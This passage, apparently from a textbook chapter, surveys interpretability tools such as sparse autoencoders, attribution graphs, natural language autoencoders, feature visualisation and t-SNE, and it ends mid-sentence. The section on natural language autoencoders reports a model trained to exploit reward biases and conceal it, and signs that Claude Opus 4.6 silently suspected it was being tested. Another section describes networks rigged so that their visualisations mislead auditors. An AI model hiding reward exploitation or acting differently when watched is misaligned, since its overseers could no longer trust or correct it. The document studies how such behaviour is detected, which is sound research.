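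Attention weights in language models are easy to draw. BertViz, which Jesse Vig published in 2019, connects each token to the tokens it attends to, with stronger lines for larger weights. Readers may take a strong line between "she" and "Maria" as evidence that the model used "Maria" to interpret "she". *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts how such displays led to a dispute over whether attention is enough to explain what happens inside a model.

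Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights often don't explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The weights often agreed only weakly with gradients and with the change in output after removing a word. Shuffling the weights among the words often changed the prediction very little. For many texts, they could also find a very different set of weights that led to almost the same prediction, so a heatmap of the weights could have highlighted other words.

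Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year that a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had altered the weights afterwards, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with different attention weights. They then gave the original and new weights to a simpler network that processed each word on its own. The original weights generally helped this network more, which suggests that they contained information about the task. On some datasets, though, fixing all the weights to be equal barely reduced accuracy, so there was little for attention to explain.

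Both sides' results are compatible with using BertViz to form a guess, but neither supports treating a heatmap as the only possible explanation of a prediction. In a transformer, each attention weight multiplies a value vector, so the vector's length also matters. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, so the thinner line in BertViz would represent the larger contribution.

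### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to catalogue because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those concepts as separate directions, called features. *ConceptViz* gives the standard equations for an activation vector $x$:

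$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ is usually ReLU or a variant. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoders behind ConceptViz turn 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Training minimises a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

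$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Suppose $x = (2, 2)$, and the autoencoder has three directions of length 1: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$. It can rebuild $x$ almost exactly from the first two with activations of 2 and 2, or from the diagonal alone with an activation of 2.83. The penalty is $4\lambda$ for the first option and $2.83\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the activation slightly too low, because the loss for the diagonal is lowest at $2.83 - \lambda/2$. Some autoencoders avoid this by limiting the number of active features directly.

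An autoencoder's training loss has no term for human concepts, so someone still has to work out what each feature means. Plausible-looking features can appear even when researchers train the autoencoder on a random network.

### Judging a label on a feature page

Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, has a page for each feature. The page shows a short label written by an AI model and evidence that readers can use to check the label.

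The most direct evidence is a list of the passages with the highest activations. For the Gemma features that ConceptViz uses, these come from 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. A feature that activates once in a million tokens would have only about five examples. The page also lists the tokens that the feature promotes, which the software finds by multiplying the unembedding matrix by the feature's direction, $W_U\,d$. Activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. A feature labelled "superheroes" that is active on a tenth of ordinary text is probably mislabelled. Readers can also type in their own text to see where the feature activates.

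Each kind of evidence can fail. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that an older method labelled as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens the feature promoted were all cities, so a newer method labelled it "cities". For another feature, the promoted tokens were no help. The older method labelled it "citation numbers", but the token straight after each peak in activation was always "8", so the feature seems to predict an 8, which a reader who looked only at the highlighted tokens would have missed.

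One scenario in *ConceptViz* follows a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The feature promotes "plant", "plants" and "planted", which fits the label. But one of the strongly activating passages used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature responds at least partly to the word itself, and the label is too narrow. The user then steered the model by adding multiples of the feature's direction to its activations while it continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. More of the feature produced more botanical words, and less of it moved the text towards feelings and surroundings, which shows that the direction affects the output.

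Trying examples that should not activate a feature also helps. In another scenario, a feature that responded to superhero names also responded to Harry Potter, but not to Hercules or the legendary Monkey King, Sun Wukong. The user concluded that the feature was specific to entertainment franchises, which testing only Superman and Batman could not have shown.

As of 2026, Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, and lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors. Its models range from GPT-2 to recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It hosts work from organisations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Anthropic, and has pages for probes and for newer methods such as the Jacobian lens, which reads activations as vocabulary tokens. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, report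 that Neuronpedia runs more than 20 models live.

ConceptViz lets users search this kind of collection by concept. The user types a phrase, and the system ranks the model's layers by how well their feature labels match it. It then shows the features of a chosen layer on a map. It also plots a feature's activation on passages against how closely each passage matches the feature's label, which makes passages like the factory one stand out. Because the search compares the phrase with labels, it can miss a relevant feature whose label is wrong.

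The user study for *ConceptViz* had twelve computer science students, all with some experience of language model research and some knowledge of sparse autoencoders. After a 20-minute introduction, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept they chose. Average ratings for the ten questionnaire items ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, with ease of learning the lowest. One participant said that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful. The study did not compare *ConceptViz* with another tool, and it reported ratings and comments but not how many students found a suitable feature. The results show that people with this background liked the system, but not that it helped them find better features than browsing Neuronpedia would have.

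### Attribution graphs

A feature page describes one feature on many texts, while an attribution graph shows the interactions among many features on one text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The question is whether the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step or has memorised the answer.

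Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build the graph. They first train transcoders to imitate the model's feedforward blocks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder takes a block's input and predicts its output, using features that are mostly inactive. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

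$$a^{\ell} = \operatorname{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation of that layer's feedforward output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Replacing the feedforward blocks with the transcoders gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

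For the prompt under study, the software then corrects the replacement so that it matches the original exactly. It adds whatever each layer's imitation got wrong as an error node, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. With these fixed, the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a weight, and the edges into $t$ add up to its value before the threshold:

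$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight towards a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge between them has a value of 2.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the software prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the researcher groups similar ones by hand into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital". There is also a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

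The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer became "Sacramento". *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes similar tests in Neuronpedia's interface. Suppressing "capital" changed the answer to "Texas", and suppressing "Texas" changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York.

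These tests are only partly independent of the graph. The software holds layers before a chosen point at their altered values, so Lindsey and colleagues note that direct effects on features before that point are guaranteed to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, but even these can be ambiguous. In a graph for $36 + 59$, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

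An error node marks a gap in the explanation. Researchers can't interpret it, and it has edges to later features but none leading into it, so any path traced back to one ends there. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small part of the mechanism.

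Anthropic released the method as a library, *circuit-tracer*, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a browser interface for it on Neuronpedia. Several groups have since reproduced many of the findings on smaller models. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that in many cases the graphs had too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. They also call the graphs "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The graphs instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Both could describe the same computation, but a researcher with only the graphs would not have discovered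 the helix.

### Attention heads on ordinary text

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention in terms of features. HeadVis, which Anthropic released in 2026, uses the same idea to examine individual attention heads, and Neuronpedia now has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

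HeadVis (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) starts with a scatter plot of attention heads, from which the user picks one with an extreme score, for instance for repeating earlier sequences. It shows where the head attends in ordinary text, then breaks an attention weight down into pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. The researchers used it to study a head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width. They found that the head also connects the two halves of split words and the two tokens that make up years such as 1776. When they tested one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, which they had not expected from the examples.

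Another head is further evidence that attention shouldn't be interpreted from tokens alone. It attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. BertViz would have drawn a strong line to the word "a", but the text was about Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to detect places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four cities from one country and one from another, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. Luger and colleagues still don't know what the head does in many other texts.

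### Activations translated into English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with several short paragraphs of English. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. The two train together to reduce the average error:

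$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \operatorname{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation. The resulting descriptions are readable but often wrong in detail. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a passage's theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

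The descriptions have still helped researchers find things to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In a separate test, AI agents audited a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system and to hide that it did so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this as the root cause of the model's quirks without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, and neither tool significantly increased the number of individual quirks the agents found.

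The method also detected suspicions that a model did not express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 tokens in each transcript for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, and the flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers caution that the percentages are useful only for comparisons, because checking more tokens would raise them.

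*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation, much as an address picks out a house without describing what happens inside. An explanation is faithful if the activation plays the role that the text gives it, and the paper considers interventions like those in the Dallas example a direct test of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried such an intervention when Claude had to write a rhyme for "grab it" and the description suggested that it was already planning to use "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, made related edits, converted the difference into a direction and steered the model with it. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

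More training doesn't necessarily reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that long training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks. Bazzani and Mossing's extensions, which include using activations from several layers and positions, reduced false claims and improved results. Anyone can try the method on two open models on Neuronpedia, where *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) warns users about confabulation.

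### Chat assistants and code libraries

*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat assistant that chooses and runs interpretability tools for the user. If someone asks how a model attends to the word "she", a language model rewrites the request and can make up a suitable sentence. A router picks the tool whose description best matches the question, such as BertViz or the TransformerLens library. The language model then explains the resulting display. Users don't need to write code, but the paper reports no user study and no check of the explanations' accuracy. A fluent explanation of an attention map could easily leave readers unaware of the doubts that Jain and Wallace raised.

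Researchers write code for experiments that no interface offers. Dumas (2025) compares the two main libraries, TransformerLens and NNsight. TransformerLens provides its own versions of many transformers, with the same names for the same parts, but its developers have to adapt each new design by hand, and the results can differ slightly from the original model's. NNsight runs the original models from Hugging Face, the main public collection, so it preserves their exact behaviour but also their inconsistent names. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in LLaMA. Dumas' library, nnterp, adds a common set of names to NNsight, so `model.layers_output[5]` works for both models. It also includes functions for methods such as the logit lens and steering.

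All three require programming because the researcher has to specify which activation to read or change, at which layer and token, and at what point in the run. Mistakes don't always produce an error message. In 2025, a Hugging Face update changed the output of some Qwen and Llama layers. These layers had returned a tuple, a container whose first item was the activations, but now returned the activations directly. Code that took the first item would then get only the activations for the first text in a batch, and could keep running with them. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. nnterp detected the change on the first day because it tests each model when loading it, for example by checking that layer outputs have the expected shape and that changing an activation affects the output.

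## How can a whole layer be pictured and compared?

Libraries such as NNsight can give a researcher a layer's activations as a table, with one row per input and hundreds or thousands of columns. Such a table is too large to read directly, so some methods turn activations back into images, which works best for image networks. Others plot each row as a dot or sort the rows into groups. A score called CKA measures how similar two tables are, and the tables may come from different layers or networks.

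### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation leaves a trained network's weights alone and changes the input instead. A program starts with random noise, uses backpropagation to find how each pixel affects some objective $J$, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 such steps for each image. The result is an approximate solution to

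$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\,J(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where $R$ is a penalty for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its strength. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the basic problem under the name activation maximisation.

Without a penalty, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but that people can't recognise as anything. A common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. Some researchers restrict the search to images that a separate generator network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from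 the generator.

The objective determines how much of the network the image is about. Writing $a_{i,j,c}$ for the activation at position $(i,j)$ in channel $c$ (one feature map), the main choices are:

| Target | Objective $J$ |
|---|---|
| One unit | $a_{i,j,c}$ |
| One channel | $\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j,c}$ |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{i,j,c} a_{i,j,c}^2$ |
| An output class | The class's logit $s_k$ |

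Olah and colleagues got better images of a class by maximising its logit than by maximising its probability. One possible reason is that the program can raise the probability of "espresso" just by making every other class less likely.

The DeepDream objective squares each activation, which favours units that are already active. If two units have activations of 3 and 1, raising the first by 0.1 adds 0.61 to the objective, while raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.21. The image therefore tends to fill with whichever patterns were strongest early on. It shows something that excites the layer, but not everything the layer can represent.

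Even an image for a single channel can show only part of what the channel responds to. One of Olah and colleagues' images seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several images at once and optimised them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responded mostly to fur. Photographs that activated the channel supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another channel, the same technique produced cats, foxes and car bodies, so that channel may not respond to any single concept.

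### Misleading feature visualisations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. They began with Inception-V1, an image classifier, and an output unit $F$ that responds to feathers. They then trained a small classifier, $E$, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. A new unit, $A$, combines $F$ with a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. In simplified form:

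$$A = \operatorname{ReLU}(D - kE) + \operatorname{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

Here $k$ is a large constant, such as 100. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualisation, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues could do this to every output unit at once, and in one version they made a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ was correct 99.49% of the time.

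Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to manipulate the synthetic images without a classifier. These images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph, so the researchers added components that stay at zero until an activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In another network, ResNet-50, this made the synthetic images for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

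A company could use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, although Geirhos and colleagues think this may rarely be plausible. Their test of an unmodified Inception-V1 matters to more people. For each class, they compared the network's activations for a synthetic image with its activations for photographs of that class. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were as similar as those for photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, the activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for photographs of pizza as to those for the synthetic cat.

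Some of this gap is expected because early layers respond to colours and textures, and synthetic images have unusual ones. But middle layers respond to parts of objects, so a good synthetic image of a cat should activate them much as a photo of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence covers only the output classes of one network and one way of making the images, so hidden units might give different results.

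Feature visualisation also has a mathematical limit. Geirhos and colleagues prove that someone who knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the inputs that produce them, can't guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than the midpoint between those two activations. This is true even if they also know that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls as its inputs rise. For example, for a single input between 0 and 1, the functions $x^{10}$ and $x^{0.1}$ are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so a perfect feature visualisation would be the same for both. At $x = 0.5$, however, the first gives 0.001 and the second 0.93.

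Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring, rather than confirming, what a unit detects. If an image found in Microscope or made with Lucid looks like a doughnut, the user has a reason to test the unit on photographs of doughnuts, but the image alone is not evidence that the unit detects them.

### Feature inversion

With a different objective, a similar optimisation can show what a layer has kept from one particular photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took the activations $\Phi(x_0)$ that a photograph $x_0$ produced in a layer and searched for an image that would reproduce them. Leaving out some scaling, they minimised

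$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

The search can't always recover the original, because many network operations discard information. ReLU turns both −3 and −7 into 0. Max pooling keeps only the 5 from a block containing 5, 1, 2 and 0, so any arrangement of those four numbers gives the same result. After several such steps, very different photographs may have nearly the same activations.

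Mahendran and Vedaldi tried this on a close copy of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, using 100 photographs that were not in its training data. They inverted each of its 20 steps, counting ReLU and pooling separately. They could recover the photograph almost exactly from the first few steps. Reconstructions from the later convolutional layers were blurrier but still faithful. The next layers, with 4,096 units each, gave collages of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. For one picture of a flamingo, the reconstruction showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes, because the network had kept little information by that depth about how many birds there were or where they stood.

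The last step has only 1,000 activations, one per class. Its reconstructions had the lowest average error of any step, 8.5%, yet they looked least like the originals. This is possible because the error measures the difference in activations, not pixels, and very different images can produce almost the same activations. With a weaker penalty, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images barely looked natural.

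Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore made several reconstructions from the same activations, each starting from different noise. If a feature varies between them, such as the flamingo's position, the layer doesn't determine it. Features they share are either information the layer has kept or a result of the penalty, which favours smooth images.

A blurry reconstruction may also mean that the search worked badly. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to turn activations back into images. This network could recover colours and rough outlines from the higher layers and even from the final class probabilities. But a trained network can also learn what photographs usually look like. If the probabilities favour a lakeside, it can make the lower half of the image blue without any direct information about the colour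 of the water. With either approach, later layers may not use a detail that survives in an earlier one.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Inversion deals with one input at a time. To view thousands of inputs together, researchers usually treat each input's activations as a point and project the points onto a plane, for example with the Embedding Projector.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the plane in which the points are most spread out. Its first axis is the direction $v$ of length 1 that maximises

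$$\sum_i \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the activation vector for input $i$ and $\bar h$ is the mean vector. The second axis is the best direction at right angles to the first. Projecting points in this way can shorten the distance between them but never lengthen it. Two dots that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the layer. Two dots that touch may still be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out, just as (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) coincide when someone plots only the first two coordinates. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that people often use PCA to look for clusters, although it is poorly suited to this.

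The t-SNE algorithm is better at separating clusters because it concentrates on neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. First, the software converts the distances from point $i$ to all the others into shares that add up to one:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert h_i - h_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

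Close neighbours get large shares. The user sets a number called the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the software picks each $\sigma_i$ to match. It then combines the shares in both directions into one value per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points. The dots in the plane, $y_i$, have similar values, $q_{ij}$, which are proportional to $1/(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)$. Finally, the software moves the dots around to make the two sets of values as alike as possible, by minimising

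$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Because $\sigma_i$ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, the plot evens out differences in density. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the clusters came out about the same size. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. For three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 gave a good impression of the layout, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the settings they tried did. They also plotted 500 random points at a perplexity of 2 and got what looked like dramatic clusters.

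Bergam and colleagues proved that even a perfect-looking t-SNE plot is weak evidence of how distinct the clusters are. Suppose that squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $e^{-1000/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. The plot can therefore be exactly the same. But the distances rise from 1 and 3 to 31.64 and 31.76, so the clusters practically disappear from the data. The silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, falls from 0.67 to 0.004.

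The order of the distances is still the same, so each point keeps its nearest neighbours, but the plot doesn't show how much nearer they are. This matters because points in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equidistant. In such data, Bergam and colleagues could destroy two visible clusters by adding one point at the centre of all the others. If the points are all about 1 apart, the centre is only about 0.71 from each, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point.

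t-SNE can also miss clusters that exist. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) reports real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show, even with different settings or a better optimiser.

*UMAP* (2018) introduced a similar method that has become about as popular. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges dots in the plane so that their links match. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to draw a map of data analyses, advises readers to trust closeness most. A large distance between two dots means only that the items are unrelated, and a dot's absolute position means nothing because the axes are arbitrary. Even closeness needs checking, because any method that reduces data to a small fixed number of dimensions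 must misrepresent some neighbourhoods for almost all datasets, according to a proof cited by Bergam and colleagues.

| Method | What it mainly preserves | What not to read from the plot |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The directions of greatest variation | That two nearby dots have similar activations, or that there are no clusters |
| t-SNE | Near neighbours | Cluster sizes, densities, distances between clusters, how distinct clusters are |
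| UMAP | Near neighbours, with somewhat more of the overall layout | Cluster densities, exact distances, position along an axis |

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP for unsuitable tasks, such as comparing distances between clusters. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. In interviews with Jeon and colleagues, researchers described the two methods as "immune to criticism".

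Experts disagree about whether t-SNE can reveal outliers. Jeon and colleagues class finding them as a suitable use of t-SNE, while Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot can't place one point far from all the rest and show that extreme outliers often end up inside a cluster. They may disagree partly because they define "outlier" differently. Jeon and colleagues include points whose cluster membership is uncertain, which a plot of neighbours might well reveal, whereas Bergam and colleagues are concerned with points that are far from everything. Listing the inputs whose original activations are farthest from the rest is enough to find the second kind, without a plot. A researcher who sees clusters in a plot should also measure distances within and between them in the full layer before drawing conclusions.

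### Activation atlases

A plot of dots doesn't show what the inputs in a region have in common. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) combined UMAP with feature inversion to fill the plot with pictures. They ran a million training photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They laid out these vectors on a plane with UMAP, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and made an image for each average. They also labelled each cell with the class it supported most, which they estimated by multiplying the activations by the gradient of each class's logit.

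In the atlas for a middle layer, a region of animal heads is followed by fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and open water. Comparing atlases of different layers shows how concepts combine. For example, sand and water are separate in a middle layer but merge in a late layer into something like a sandbar.

The best evidence that atlases can be informative is that one led Carter and colleagues to an odd mistake nobody had been looking for, which they then confirmed on photographs rather than synthetic images. When they compared the cells for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one shark cell looked like red stitching, and its strongest label was "baseball". They guessed that the network used the same pattern for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". They then tried ten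 such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the classification changed to the intended class about 40% of the time. This success rate is for patches they had selected as promising, and they stress that many comparisons don't reveal mistakes like this.

UMAP's settings affect an atlas's layout, and averaging within each grid cell can hide differences between activations. If a cell contains the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), its picture is based on their average, (2, 2), which may not match the activations for any real photograph. An atlas also covers only the inputs used to make it. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough, but adding more photographs won't help if they are the wrong kind. Comparison is also difficult because the same concept can appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers. Carter and colleagues write that even atlases of two slightly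 different models are hard to compare.

### Neural activation patterns

The software that Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) present in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* groups inputs that have similar activations across a whole layer. It shows the user the inputs themselves instead of plotting them on a plane or generating synthetic images.

In a convolutional layer, the software first summarises each feature map, for example by its mean, so that a dog on the left counts the same as a dog on the right. It then divides each unit's activations by the largest absolute value the unit reaches for any input:

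$$\hat a_{i,u} = \frac{a_{i,u}}{\max_k |a_{k,u}|}$$

Without this step, a unit that ranges from 0 to 10 would count far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1. Finally, a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups of inputs. The user doesn't have to choose the number of groups, and by default each group must have at least five inputs. Each group is a neural activation pattern, or NAP.

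In a late layer of a version of ResNet-50, one NAP consisted of photographs of people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues checked the training data and found that nearly all the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, showed someone holding one. The network may therefore have learned to recognise anglers, just as Tiny VGG might recognise espresso by its white cup. The NAP doesn't prove this, because the network could group the photographs by the people in them and still use the fish to classify them. Showing it tench under water and anglers without fish would test this directly.

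The groups depend on how the software summarises each feature map. In an early layer of another network, the software grouped product photographs on white backgrounds with ordinary scenes that had bright areas when it used each map's maximum. Using the mean and standard deviation separated the two best. The number of NAPs depends on the number of inputs as well as the layer, since more inputs generally produce more and finer groups. Early layers tend to yield fewer NAPs, and these are harder to interpret, perhaps because few photographs share the same combination of edges and colours.

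Eight machine learning practitioners gave similar names to most of the groups of images Bäuerle and colleagues showed them, such as "winged animals" for one set. This suggests that the examples in the paper are easy to interpret but, as Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the network groups the images for the reason people infer.

### Comparing layers with CKA

Because atlases of different networks don't line up, researchers who want to compare layers usually calculate a score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls one of the most widely used. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation tables of two layers for the same inputs, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version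 of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

If each layer has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two. Suppose a unit's responses to three inputs are (1, −1, 0), and another's are (2, −2, 0). Both lists already have a mean of zero, so

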